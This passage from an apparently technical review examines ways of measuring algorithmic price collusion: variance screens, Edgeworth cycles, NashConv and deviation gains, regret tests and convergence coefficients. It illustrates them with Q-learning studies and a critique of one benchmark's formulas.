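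Theory offers two explanations for such steady cartel prices. Members may find it hard to agree on each change, and they may pass on only part of a change in costs to avoid making customers suspicious. A variance screen is also practical because it needs only price data, whereas judging whether a price is too high usually requires cost data that authorities rarely have.

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then applied the screen to more than 260 petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002. They looked for groups of neighbouring stations with high average prices and unusually low variation, and found none. The most variable station's coefficient of variation was only about one and a half times that of the least variable. The researchers acknowledged that the stations might have been competing or the screen might have missed a cartel. They remained unsure whether screening was a good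 use of enforcement resources.

Other cartels show that a screen based on price variance can fail. *The Impact of Collusion on Price Behavior* (Bolotova, Connor and Miller, 2005) reports that the variance of lysine prices was lower during the main period of a price-fixing conspiracy than before or after it, but that the variance of citric acid prices was higher during the conspiracy in that market. One likely reason is that a cartel may need months or years to raise prices to its target, and the variance measured over the conspiracy includes that rise. The lowest variance in the lysine data came during a four-month lapse in the cartel, which the paper attributes partly to the short period.

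The published figures are also evidence against any universal cut-off. The coefficient of variation was about 0.08 for lysine in the main cartel period and 0.07 for citric acid. Both values are closer to the perch market's 0.095 after its cartel collapsed than to its 0.022 during the conspiracy. A screen therefore works better when it compares a market with its own past or with similar markets.

Cartel screens that look for low price volatility can raise false alarms because prices may be steady for innocent reasons. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues note that a company that sets prices centrally for its own petrol stations may change them less than independent owners do. A program that adds a fixed markup to a constant cost has zero volatility even if it uses no information about its rivals. The OECD reports growing interest in cartel screens and discusses their false positives and false negatives.

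Pricing agents weaken one argument for the variance screen because software can change a price at almost no cost. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues expected cartels to find it costly to disguise themselves with extra price changes, since changing and coordinating prices takes effort.

Simulated agents can nevertheless produce the price rigidity that the screen is meant to detect. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) simulates Q-learning agents that observe whether demand is high or low. Agents that put a high weight on future profit charged the same supracompetitive price in both conditions. Agents with a medium weight more often charged less when demand was high, which reduced the incentive to undercut. Removing seasonal changes before measuring volatility would hide this difference between the two groups.

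### Edgeworth cycles

Volatile prices don't guarantee competition. In an Edgeworth cycle, sellers repeatedly undercut each other until one raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again, which produces a sawtooth pattern in prices over time.

*A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) shows how such a cycle can be an equilibrium. Its model has two sellers who, unlike those in the reference market, offer identical products and take turns setting prices. All buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if prices are equal. In the worked example, production costs nothing and the available prices are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1.

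Starting from 4/6, the sellers take turns cutting the price by one step until it reaches zero. At that point neither earns anything, and both would benefit if one of them raised its price. But the seller that raises its price has no customers at first, and its rival can then undercut it. Each therefore waits for the other and raises its price to 5/6 only with some probability. Once one seller has done so, the other responds with 4/6 and the price cuts begin again.

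The same market also has an equilibrium in which both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1/2 forever, because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Costs and demand are identical in the two cases, so an observer cannot use them to predict which pattern will occur. Maskin and Tirole prove that even in a symmetric price cycle, patient sellers together earn, on average, at least half of what a monopolist would.

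*Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) tested Q-learning agents in this market. With seven available prices, about two-thirds of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with a fixed price above the competitive level. With 25, almost none reached an equilibrium, and prices typically cycled. The same seller raised its price every time, and its rival benefited from following. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark. The researcher chooses the number of available prices, and here that choice largely determined whether the market looked stable.

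Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, repeated the seven-price version and sorted 1,000 runs by their final prices. The competitive profit benchmark, 0.061 per seller, comes from an Edgeworth cycle.

| Final pattern | Runs | Average of the lower price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 295 | 0.30 | 0.094 |
| Steady near 1/3 | 420 | 0.33 | 0.110 |
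| Steady near 1/2 | 252 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Steady near 2/3 | 33 | 0.67 | 0.111 |

Every group earned more than the benchmark. A screen for low variance would have flagged the 705 steady runs and missed the 295 with cycles. Siegieda warns that frequent price changes make cycles look competitive even though the average price stays near the monopoly level. But that average includes the price of the more expensive seller, who sells nothing in this market. Buyers pay the lower of the two prices, which averaged 0.30 in the cycling runs, less than in any of the steady groups.

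Steady prices are not always higher. When Siegieda removed one seller's memory of past prices, every run ended with a steady price, but in 742 of the 1,000 runs that price was only 1/6. Profit was then 0.069, barely above the benchmark. Sellers in the reference market also have zero volatility if they charge the one-shot Nash price of 1.473 every week. An observer therefore needs to know the price level as well as its volatility, and needs some estimate of the competitive price for comparison.

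Similar saw-tooth patterns occur regularly in real petrol markets, many of which are suspected of tacit collusion (coordination without an explicit agreement). Klein also describes a study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu of German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. Where two competing stations had both done so, margins rose by an average of 28%. The increase was gradual, so a measurement taken soon after adoption would have understated it.

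### When training already penalises price changes

A volatility score is most informative when the agents have no direct incentive to keep prices steady. In the 2025 benchmark, however, Hazenberg and colleagues built a penalty for price moves into the reward for all three kinds of learning agent, based on the square of the price change. Their software also smoothed price adjustments before applying them.

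Squaring penalizes one large change much more than several small ones. If the penalty is the square of the percentage change, a single 10% increase has a penalty of 100, while ten 1% increases have a total penalty of 10. An agent can therefore reduce its penalty by spreading a change over several weeks. This makes the largest change much smaller but has little effect on the mean change over the whole period, because the small steps add up to about the same movement. If no step exceeds 1%, the threshold measure also falls to zero.

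The penalty does little to stop a slow, persistent increase. A price that rises by 1% a week for two years incurs a penalty of about 103 units, almost the same as a single 10% increase, but ends up at nearly three times its starting level. This risk matters for the benchmark because demand in the simulation hardly responded to price. Hazenberg and colleagues report that several types of agent, including MADQN and QMIX, exploited this by raising prices over successive episodes.

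Low volatility in these agents is therefore partly a result of training them with a reward that penalizes it. It does not show that agents seeking only revenue would choose steady prices. The agents are also hard to compare with the rule-following sellers, whose volatility comes directly from their rules. Comparisons among the learning agents are more informative because they all faced the same form of penalty, although their different exploration methods still affect the scores.

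Amma's agents had no such penalty, but the simulation kept their prices within 30% of a reference price. If that reference price is fixed, the coefficient of variation cannot exceed about 0.31, whatever the agents learn.

Researchers could separate learned stability from imposed stability by training the same agents with several penalty weights, including zero, and reporting volatility and revenue for each. If prices remained steady without the penalty, the penalty could not be the cause. If volatility rose sharply, the original stability score would mainly reflect the researchers' choice of reward.

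## Distance to Nash equilibrium, or what a seller could gain by pricing differently

A seller can hold its price steady even when another price would earn it more, so volatility does not show whether a market is near Nash equilibrium. Two kinds of measures address that question. Outcome distances compare observed prices or profits with benchmarks, and incentive distances measure how much more a seller could earn by switching strategies.

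### Comparing prices and profits with benchmarks

The price gap is the average price minus the one-shot Nash price. If both sellers in the reference market charge 1.60, the gap is 0.127. The normalised price index divides this gap by the distance between the two benchmarks, so that markets with different price levels can be compared. In this example, the index is 0.28.

Calvano and colleagues' profit gain applies the same rescaling to profit:

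profit gain = (average profit − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223)

The price index and the profit gain agree at 0 and 1 but differ in between. If both sellers charge 1.775, the price index is 0.67 and the profit gain is 0.87. Profit changes little near its maximum, so at 1.775 the sellers already have most of the extra profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report a mean price index of 0.668, which is consistent with the profit gain of about 85% that Calvano and colleagues report, because both figures fit an average price near 1.775.

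An average can also hide a conflict between sellers. If one seller charges 1.50 and the other 1.90, the price index is 0.50, the same as if both charged 1.70. But the cheaper seller's profit gain is 1.32, while the other's is −0.76 because it earns less than it would at the Nash price. The plain average is 0.28, which looks like mild collusion. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, use a mean that penalises such imbalance. They take the square root of each profit gain's absolute value, restore its sign, average the results and square that average, which gives 0.02 for these two sellers. They acknowledge that the choice of mean is subjective.

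### Benchmarks when stock is limited

All of these measures need benchmark prices, but some markets have no formula for calculating those prices. Friedrich and colleagues study sellers with a fixed stock and a deadline, such as airlines selling seats on one flight. They use the reference market's demand function, scaled to 1,000 buyers in each of 20 periods. Each seller has enough stock to sell 440 units per period, but would sell about 471 at the usual Nash price of 1.473.

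In the monopoly benchmark, a single optimiser chooses all prices to maximise total profit. The Nash benchmark treats the whole selling season as one simultaneous choice. Each seller picks a list of 20 prices before sales begin, and a numerical method searches for lists where no seller could earn more by changing only its own. The paper proves that such lists are also a Nash equilibrium when sellers choose their prices period by period.

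With the stock limit, the monopoly price stays at 1.925, but the Nash price rises to 1.693. A seller close to its limit gains little from undercutting, because it cannot serve the extra buyers. An analyst who ignored the limit would calculate a price index of 0.49 at 1.693 and suspect collusion in a competitive market.

Tighter stock limits also make the index more sensitive to price changes. With stock for 440 units per period, a price rise of 0.05 adds 0.22 to the index, compared with 0.11 when stock is unlimited. When each seller has only enough stock for its monopoly sales, about 365 units per period, the two benchmarks are equal, so calculating the index would mean dividing by zero.

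### Measuring the incentive to switch

Deviation gain needs no monopoly benchmark. The analyst holds the other sellers' strategies fixed, finds the seller's best response, and subtracts what the seller earns now:

deviation gain = profit from the best response − current profit

When both sellers charge the joint-monopoly price of 1.925, either could raise its profit by 0.074 by switching alone to the best response of about 1.66. NashConv, the sum of the two sellers' deviation gains, is therefore 0.148.

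The sellers could not both collect these gains. If both cut their prices to 1.66, each would earn 0.293, less than before. NashConv measures what each seller could gain by changing its price while the others keep theirs, so it does not predict what would happen if they all changed prices at once.

Some researchers report the largest deviation gain instead of the sum, NashConv. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, calls the largest gain exploitability and notes that both measures are zero only at a Nash equilibrium. When one seller charges 1.50 and the other 1.90, the higher-priced seller could gain 0.099 by cutting its price to 1.48, and the lower-priced seller could gain 0.029 by raising its price to 1.65. Exploitability is 0.099 and NashConv is 0.127. If both sellers charged 1.70, NashConv would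 be 0.034, even though the price index is 0.50 in both cases.

The sum of the sellers' possible gains tends to grow with the number of sellers, so an analyst should divide it by that number before comparing markets of different sizes. The sum is more practical than the maximum for programs that search for an equilibrium, because it changes more smoothly. In a three-player card game, Ganzfried found that minimising the sum reduced exploitability (the maximum gain) to 0.0016, while minimising exploitability directly reduced it only to 0.0236.

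Real learners rarely reach the point where the gain from changing price is exactly zero, so researchers often look for an approximate equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024, in the survey *Learning in Mean Field Games*). Two sellers who both price at 1.925 are in an ε-equilibrium of the one-shot game for any ε of about 0.074 or more. The label therefore means little unless the study states ε and compares it with the sellers' profits.

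| Both sellers charge | Price index | Profit gain | Best one-shot reply | Deviation gain per seller | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | −0.38 | −0.68 | 1.40 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| 1.473 | 0 | 0 | 1.473 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 1.53 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 1.775 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.60 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| 1.925 | 1 | 1 | 1.66 | 0.074 | 0.148 |
| 2.20 | 1.61 | 0.53 | 1.74 | 0.205 | 0.411 |

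The deviation gain can be small even when the price is not close to the Nash price. When sellers charge 1.60, the price is 28% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, but each seller could raise its profit by only 2% by switching to its best reply. Profit is nearly flat around the best reply, so a seller loses little by being slightly off it. The gain grows quickly at higher prices, reaching 10% of profit at 1.775 and 22% at 1.925.

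Nearness to equilibrium does not measure welfare either. NashConv is higher when both sellers charge 1.30 than when both charge 1.60, although buyers are better off at 1.30. A price war and a cartel can both be far from the one-shot equilibrium, so an analyst also needs the price index to tell which is happening.

### When rivals can react

Every deviation gain in the table is calculated with the rival's price held fixed. In repeated play the rival can react, so the analyst has to compare whole strategies by the profit they earn over time.

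Suppose both sellers keep their price at 1.925 because each threatens to charge 1.473 forever if the other deviates. With a discount factor of 0.95, the future profit a seller would lose by undercutting exceeds the one-off gain, so NashConv for the repeated game is zero. At the same prices, NashConv for the one-shot game is 0.148 in every period.

The one-shot calculation can also miss an incentive. Suppose both sellers charge 1.473, and seller 2 always copies seller 1's previous price. One-shot NashConv is zero. But if seller 1 raised its price to 1.925, it would earn only 0.118 in the first period and then, once seller 2 had matched the increase, 0.337 in every later period. That is worth 6.53, compared with 4.46 for staying at 1.473.

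A high one-shot NashConv means that sellers are passing up immediate profit, but it does not show whether they are making a mistake or avoiding a reaction from rivals that would reduce their later profits.

Sellers have less reason to keep prices high when they know which period is the last. No seller can punish a price cut in that period, so every seller should price competitively. Sellers can foresee this, so a threat made in the period before to punish a price cut is not credible either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first period. Friedrich and colleagues use this argument to show that, without stock limits, competitive pricing in every period is the only equilibrium of a season with a fixed end.

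Their learning agents nevertheless kept prices above the Nash level in a 20-period season, even though they had no memory of earlier seasons. The collusion index, which is calculated from the sellers' profit gains, averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN. PPO gradually adjusts a neural network's probabilities of choosing each price, and DQN is a neural-network form of Q-learning. The DQN agents raised their prices early in the season and cut them near the end. They had apparently learned that late cuts go unpunished, but not that this also removes the reason to keep prices high earlier in the season.

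### A proximity score without profits

Hazenberg and colleagues report a score called Nash Equilibrium Proximity for each of their markets. The formula is

proximity = 1 − min(1, 10 × mean price change)

where the mean price change is the average absolute percentage change over recent periods. The score is 1 when prices do not move and 0 when they move by an average of 10% or more.

The formula doesn't include profits or best responses. Two sellers in the reference market who always charge 1.925 score 1, although each could raise its profit by 22% with an immediate price cut. Two sellers who always charge the same price below cost also score 1.

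Sellers in an exact equilibrium can score badly. Suppose the unit cost in the reference market alternates weekly between 1.00 and 1.10. The one-shot Nash price then alternates between 1.473 and 1.563. Sellers who charge this price could gain nothing by pricing differently, but they score only 0.41.

The score may be based on the idea that learners stop adjusting once they have no reason to change, but they also stop for other reasons, such as a shrinking step size. If an agent starts at 1.90 and cuts its price by 0.05, then 0.025, then 0.0125 and so on, its price settles at 1.80. If both sellers do this, their proximity approaches 1 while each could still raise its profit by 11%. Small price changes therefore don't establish an ε-equilibrium, which is defined by comparing a strategy's payoff with the payoffs of alternatives. The survey by Laurière and colleagues lists exploitability separately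 from Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

In the 2025 benchmark, the market with one MADDPG agent and three rule-following sellers scored 0.9999, the market with four rule-following sellers scored 0.8502, and the market with four MADQN agents scored 0.5788. If the 10% cap never applied, these scores correspond to mean price changes of 0.001%, 1.5% and 4.2%. The scores show only that recent prices moved less in the mixed market, so they cannot support Hazenberg and colleagues' suggestion that mixed markets may encourage equilibrium-seeking behaviour.

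Other results from the same study suggest that the four rule-following sellers were far from equilibrium. Under the study's demand estimate, a 10% price increase would reduce sales by only about 0.7% and so raise revenue by about 9%.

A more direct test is the market where a MADDPG agent replaced one rule-following seller. The other three still followed fixed rules, so the change approximates a deviation by one seller. Average revenue per seller rose from £22,817 to £75,734, and the four sellers earned nearly equal amounts (Jain's index of 0.99), so the new agent earned about three times as much as a rule-following seller had. A total given elsewhere in the study for this market implies an even larger increase.

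### Seven learners in a winner-takes-all market

Bichler and colleagues calculated NashConv from actual payoffs in a tournament of seven standard learning algorithms. They ran every possible pair, including each algorithm against a copy of itself, for a total of 28 markets. They ran each market for 10 million periods with ten random seeds and measured the outcome over the last 250 periods.

Exp3, UCB and BM-RM learn only from their own profits. Follow-the-regularized-leader, full-information regret matching and weighted fictitious play use the rival's observed price to work out what every possible price would have earned. Weighted fictitious play picks the best reply to a forecast based on the rival's recent prices. The seventh algorithm is PPO.

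The market differs from the reference market. The two sellers offer identical products that cost them 0.10 per unit, and all 1,000 buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if prices are equal. Buyers pay at most 0.36, so a monopolist would charge that price and earn 260. Sellers choose from 21 evenly spaced prices between 0.10 and 0.36.

Each price step is 0.013 and adds 13 units of profit for a seller that serves every buyer. If both sellers price k steps above cost, each earns 6.5k. A seller that undercuts by one step wins all the buyers and earns 13(k − 1), which exceeds 6.5k only when k is greater than 2. The equilibria in which both sellers charge the same price are therefore at 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126.

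To calculate NashConv, Bichler and colleagues counted how often each seller used each price in the last 250 periods. For each seller, they found the single price that would have earned the most against the rival's mix of prices, then subtracted the expected profit of the seller's own mix from the expected profit at that price. This one-shot calculation treats the two sellers' prices as independent and leaves out any reaction by the rival.

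In 25 of the 28 markets, prices ended at the competitive level and NashConv was at most 7.1, or about 3% of the monopoly profit. The three exceptions are listed below. The price index in this market is 0 at unit cost and 1 at the monopoly price, so it can't be compared directly with the reference market's index.

| Market | Final market price | Price index | NashConv | NashConv as a share of monopoly profit |
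|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB against UCB | 0.343 | 0.93 | 217 | 83% |
| PPO against weighted fictitious play | 0.219 | 0.46 | 87 | 33% |
| UCB against PPO | 0.166 | 0.25 | 47 | 18% |

The UCB pair was close to the worst case for two sellers with equal prices. If both charged 0.36, each would earn 130 but could earn 247 by undercutting, which gives a NashConv of 234. UCB chooses the price with the highest total of average profit and a bonus that is larger for prices it has rarely tried. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that each price's profits come from a fixed distribution, which is not the case when the rival is also learning.

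The price index and NashConv single out the same three markets, but this agreement is partly due to the market's design. When a tiny price cut wins every buyer, a seller can gain a lot by undercutting any price above the competitive level. Two sellers one step above the highest equilibrium price already have a NashConv of 13, which is 5% of the monopoly profit and the threshold the researchers used. In the reference market, where a price cut attracts only some of the rival's buyers, two sellers could both charge about 1.70 before NashConv reached 5% of their joint monopoly profit. Sellers halfway to the monopoly price would therefore pass a 5% threshold in that market.

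PPO maximises cumulative profit, so it could learn to keep prices high to earn more later. But it ended at competitive prices in five of its seven markets, so a long-run objective is not enough to produce high prices.

The tournament does not show whether the UCB pair was in an equilibrium of the repeated game. Bichler and colleagues say that a lasting high price is not evidence of such an equilibrium. A proper test would compare each agent's long-run profit with the most it could earn from any other strategy while its rival kept responding. They leave that test to later work.

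### Exact best responses to Q-learning agents

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran such a test on their 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the reference market. After training, they switched off learning and exploration, so each agent followed a fixed table of next prices.

The first deviation tested was the one Calvano and colleagues had used. One agent was forced to cut its price to the one-shot best reply for a single period, after which both agents followed their tables again. The cut raised profit by an average of 0.035 in the first period, but the rival's lower prices afterwards reduced discounted profit by 0.208. The deviation was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%.

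They then searched for the best plan against the same rival. Because the rival's table is fixed, this is a decision problem for one agent, with 225 situations and 15 prices to choose from in each. Dynamic programming finds the price in each situation that maximises the current profit plus 0.95 times the value of the next situation. The calculation accounts for every reaction in the rival's table.

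The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, with a median of 16.2% and a maximum of 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing an exact best response, and both agents did so in only one pair. The other 1,023 pairs were not in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, at least when starting from the situations in which their prices had settled.

A plan can succeed where a one-period cut fails. Suppose, for example, that both sellers charge 1.775, seller 1 undercuts, and seller 2 responds by charging 1.472, a response of average size in the audit. If seller 1 goes back to 1.775 in the next period, it earns only 0.163, because most buyers choose its cheaper rival. If it charges about 1.47 instead, it earns 0.223. A seller that anticipates the response can avoid much of the loss, and can also choose prices that lead its rival to a more profitable reply.

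Calvano and colleagues reported a much smaller incentive to switch. About half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium along the path of prices the agents actually followed, and the average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2%.

Training differences explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their main population for a fixed 2 million periods, while Calvano and colleagues continued until each agent's behaviour stopped changing. Five extra pairs trained under the stricter rule had an average best-response gain of 10.4%, lower than the main population's 17.5% but still far above the 0.2% in Calvano and colleagues' study.

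The rest of the gap comes mainly from the deviations that each study allowed. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier procedure, it lets an agent improve one price and then return to its own table, and it checks only situations that occur in normal play. Their own calculation lets the agent keep choosing better prices, including in situations that normal play does not reach. If no single price change were profitable in any of the 225 situations, a longer sequence of changes could not be profitable either. But checking only the few situations that occur in normal play can miss a sequence that passes through the others and earns the agent far more than any single change in those few.

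This result weakens the claim that the agents maintain high prices through punishment, as do other tests in the audit. When one agent was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. The researchers also paired each trained agent with a program that charges a high price until it is undercut, then charges the Nash price forever. Against this program, an agent earns far more by cooperating than by cutting its price. Yet 77% of the agents undercut it within four periods, which suggests that they had not learned to avoid punishment in general.

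Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try the profitable plans. Exploration has ended, and the agents' Q-tables contain poor estimates for situations they rarely visited. Most of these pairs therefore charge high prices without being in equilibrium. The finding applies to this simple form of Q-learning in one market, against rivals that have stopped learning. A rival that was still learning might adapt before the seller earned the full 17.5%.

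### Estimating the gain when an exact solution is impossible

An agent that uses a neural network may face far more than 225 situations, which makes an exact best response impractical to calculate. Researchers can instead estimate it by training a new agent. They freeze all the sellers, replace one with a learner, train the learner against the others, and compare its profit with the original seller's. Repeating this for each seller and adding up the gains gives an estimate of NashConv.

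Apart from sampling error, the estimate is a lower bound on the true deviation gain, because the new agent may not find the best possible strategy. If the new agent earns 10% more than the original seller, the true gain is at least 10%. If it earns no more, the market might be in equilibrium or the agent might have trained badly.

In the audit of Q-learning agents, the exact calculation found a profitable deviation in 1,023 pairs, but the one-period undercut was profitable in only 78. A researcher who had tried only the undercut would have judged 92% of the pairs stable.

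Researchers can improve the estimate by training several new agents with different algorithms and keeping the most profitable one, since any agent that finds a larger gain raises the lower bound. They should then measure that agent's profit in fresh simulations, because the best of many noisy results will otherwise look better than it is. Testing the method first in a market small enough to solve exactly shows how much of the true gain it finds.

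### Regret tests on price records

A competition authority usually cannot freeze a company's rivals or train a new agent against them, but it may be able to obtain records of past prices and sales. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that uses such records. They prefer it to inspecting source code, which reveals little about how a neural network behaves, and to testing an algorithm on simulated data, which cannot cover every situation the algorithm will face. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) cites a blunter approach, San Francisco's ban on using algorithms to set rents.

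The test measures regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by using different prices in the same market conditions. External regret compares the seller's actual profit with the profit from the best single price. Calibrated regret lets the analyst replace each price the seller used with a different one:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

Here p_t is the price in period t, u_t gives the profit from any price in that period, and σ is a rule such as "whenever the seller charged 1.90, charge 1.70 instead". When sellers never change their prices, both kinds of regret equal the one-shot deviation gain. In the reference market, two sellers who always charge 1.925 each have a regret of 0.074 per period.

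External regret is too weak a measure when a seller has private information. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's valuations of the two products are random numbers between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

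Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price would earn slightly less, about 0.177, so seller 1 has no external regret even though it matches its rival's high price for the more valuable buyers. If it charged 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, it would earn about 0.191, so its calibrated regret is positive.

Sellers can respond to shared information and still have low calibrated regret. For example, hotels in a business district may all charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher. Their prices move together, but each hotel can have low regret because its prices suit the demand on both weekdays and weekends.

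The authority may not know a seller's costs, so Hartline and colleagues calculate regret for every cost in a plausible range and use the lowest result. A wider range gives the seller more benefit of the doubt. In the reference market, the cartel price of 1.925 would be a best reply to a rival charging the same price if the seller's unit cost were about 1.53 instead of 1. If the authority accepts costs up to 1.20, the regret of a seller charging the cartel price falls from 0.074 to 0.030. If it accepts costs up to 1.60, regret falls to zero and the seller passes.

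The records also do not directly show what would have happened at other prices, so the algorithm has to try each price occasionally and log the probability of choosing it. If it charges 1.80 in a random 5% of periods, the analyst can multiply the sales in those periods by 20 to estimate total sales had it charged 1.80 throughout. Hartline and colleagues show how to add this experimentation to an existing algorithm. With enough data, a seller passes with high probability if its true regret is below a chosen limit, and fails with high probability if its lowest plausible regret is at least twice that limit.

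The test deliberately takes rivals' prices as given. Two sellers who sustain a price of 1.925 through credible threats are in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, but they fail the test if their costs are known. Hartline and colleagues regard such equilibria as collusive. They also object to algorithms that choose prices by predicting how rivals will react, because these can settle on prices that are not best responses in each period. Under this standard, sellers cannot defend high prices by showing that they are an equilibrium of the repeated game, even though this is central to explaining why high prices last.

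A seller can fail a regret test without colluding. Low regret is enough to show that a seller is responding competitively, but high regret may come from a poor algorithm or from a price war that has pushed prices too low. In the reference market, two sellers who both charge 1.30 each have a regret of 0.009, more than they would have if both charged 1.60. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller may fail without colluding because low-regret algorithms already exist, and they consider it reasonable to require sellers to use one.

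## Price convergence between sellers and over time

In studies of pricing agents, "convergence" can mean that sellers' prices become similar, that prices or strategies stop changing, or that prices approach a benchmark such as the one-shot Nash price. Each type of convergence needs its own measure, and a market can show any one of them without the other two.

### Agreement between sellers

Price dispersion measures how closely sellers' prices agree. It is the standard deviation of their prices for the same product in the same period, divided by the average of those prices. If one seller in the reference market charges 1.50 and the other 1.90, the standard deviation is 0.20 and the average is 1.70, so dispersion is 11.8%.

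Averaging prices over time before calculating dispersion can hide differences between sellers. If the two sellers swap prices every week, each averages 1.70 over the year, so their yearly averages show no dispersion. Calculating dispersion for each week and then averaging gives 11.8%.

### An end to learning

A stopping rule tests whether agents have finished learning. Calvano and colleagues end a session when each agent's preferred price in all 225 possible situations has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods, or when the session reaches a billion periods. Nearly all of their sessions met the first condition.

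This rule applies to strategies, and an agent with a fixed strategy can still move its price in a cycle. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, warns that prices can also be stable while the agents are still changing their strategies.

The rule is also less demanding than it sounds. Q-learning updates only the table entry for the situation and price that just occurred. By 850,000 periods, the average settling time at mid-range settings, the chance of a random price has fallen to about 0.02%. The agents therefore visit few situations during the final 100,000 periods, and their preferred prices in the others stay the same because those entries are almost never updated. Meeting the rule shows that experimentation has nearly ended, but not that the agents have found good prices for all 225 situations.

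### Distance from a competitive price

The best-known measure of approach to a benchmark is much older than pricing agents. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, divided students into buyers and sellers and gave each a card with a private limit price. They called out offers until no one else wanted to trade, then started again with the same limits. The benchmark was the price at which buyers would want as many units as sellers would supply. Smith's coefficient of convergence is

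α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀

where P₀ is the benchmark price and σ₀ is the standard deviation of trading prices around P₀, not around their own average. In the first test, with a benchmark of 2.00 dollars, α fell from 11.8% to 3.5% over five trading periods.

Because it measures deviations from the benchmark, the coefficient combines two kinds of error:

σ₀² = (variance of prices around their average) + (average price − P₀)²

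One of Smith's tests shows why it helps to separate the spread of prices from their distance to the benchmark. Every seller had the same limit of 3.10 dollars, which was also the benchmark, P₀. By the fourth period the average price was 3.32 dollars and α, which combines the two measures, was 7.6%. The gap between the average and the benchmark was 7.1% of P₀, so the spread of prices around their average was only about 3%. The traders had largely agreed on a price and it had almost stopped moving, but it was above the benchmark.

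Smith suspected that sellers were holding out because a sale at their limit earned them nothing. In a later run with real money, traders also received five cents for each trade, and by the third period every trade was at 3.10.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's first test with language models instead of students. Each model completed ten runs with 11 buyers, 11 sellers and a benchmark price of $2.00. With GPT-5.4 mini, α fell from 27.6% to 11.7% over five rounds, still about three times the students' final value. Two larger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no sustained decline and ended at 15.6% and 28.1% respectively.

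In GPT-5.4's first round, the average price across runs was exactly the benchmark of 2.00, but α was 20.1%. Trades well above and well below the benchmark cancelled out, so the average alone would have looked like perfect convergence.

The coefficient also works for sellers who post prices, with the one-shot Nash price as P₀. In the reference market, α is 20.5% both when two sellers each charge 1.775 and when one charges 1.50 and the other 1.90, so the analyst also needs a measure of dispersion. These figures weight the two sellers' prices equally, but Smith counted every trade, and the seller charging 1.50 makes 83% of the sales. Weighting each price by its sales lowers α for the unequal pair to 12.0%.

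Each of the three examples below passes one test and fails the other two. In the third example, one seller has a unit cost of 1.00 and the other 1.20, and they swap costs every week. Each seller always charges its own one-shot Nash price, which is about 1.53 or 1.61 depending on its cost that week, and α measures the distance from that price.

| Behaviour in the reference market | Dispersion | Average weekly change | Smith's α |
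|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers move together between 1.50 and 1.90 | 0 | 24% | 20.5% |
| One seller always charges 1.50, the other 1.90 | 11.8% | 0 | 20.5% |
| Costs swap weekly and both sellers follow the Nash price | 2.5% | 5% | 0 |

The sellers in the last row never agree and never settle, although neither could gain by charging a different price that week.

### A published score that its formula cannot produce

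Hazenberg and colleagues report price convergence for each of their eight markets. Their formula is

convergence = 1 − σ / M

where σ is the standard deviation of prices and M is the highest price. They describe the score as showing how closely sellers' prices align in the final period, but their list of variables defines σ as the deviation of a price series over time. The score could therefore measure either agreement or stability. Under both readings, it has a lower limit well above zero.

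To find that limit, take any set of prices between 0 and M, with mean m. No price p exceeds M, so p² is at most M × p. Averaging over all the prices, the mean of the squares is at most M × m. The variance is the mean of the squares minus m², so

σ² ≤ M × m − m² = m × (M − m)

The right-hand side is largest when m is half of M, where it equals M²/4. The standard deviation is therefore at most M/2, and the score is at least 0.5. The score is exactly 0.5 when half the prices are zero and the other half equal M.

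This proof uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of prices, n. The sample version divides by n − 1 and is larger by a factor of √(n/(n − 1)). For four prices the factor is 1.155, so the sample σ can reach 0.577 × M and the score can fall to about 0.42.

Four of the eight published values are below both limits:

- 0.0131 for four MADQN sellers
- 0.0402 for four QMIX sellers
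- 0.1329 for two MADDPG and two QMIX sellers
- 0.3698 for two MADDPG and two MADQN sellers

The printed formula cannot have produced these numbers from the prices of four sellers, because four prices always score at least 0.42. Averaging over products, weeks or simulation runs cannot explain the numbers either, because the average would also be at least 0.42. The first three values are impossible for any number of prices, since even the sample version of the formula for two prices cannot go below 0.29.

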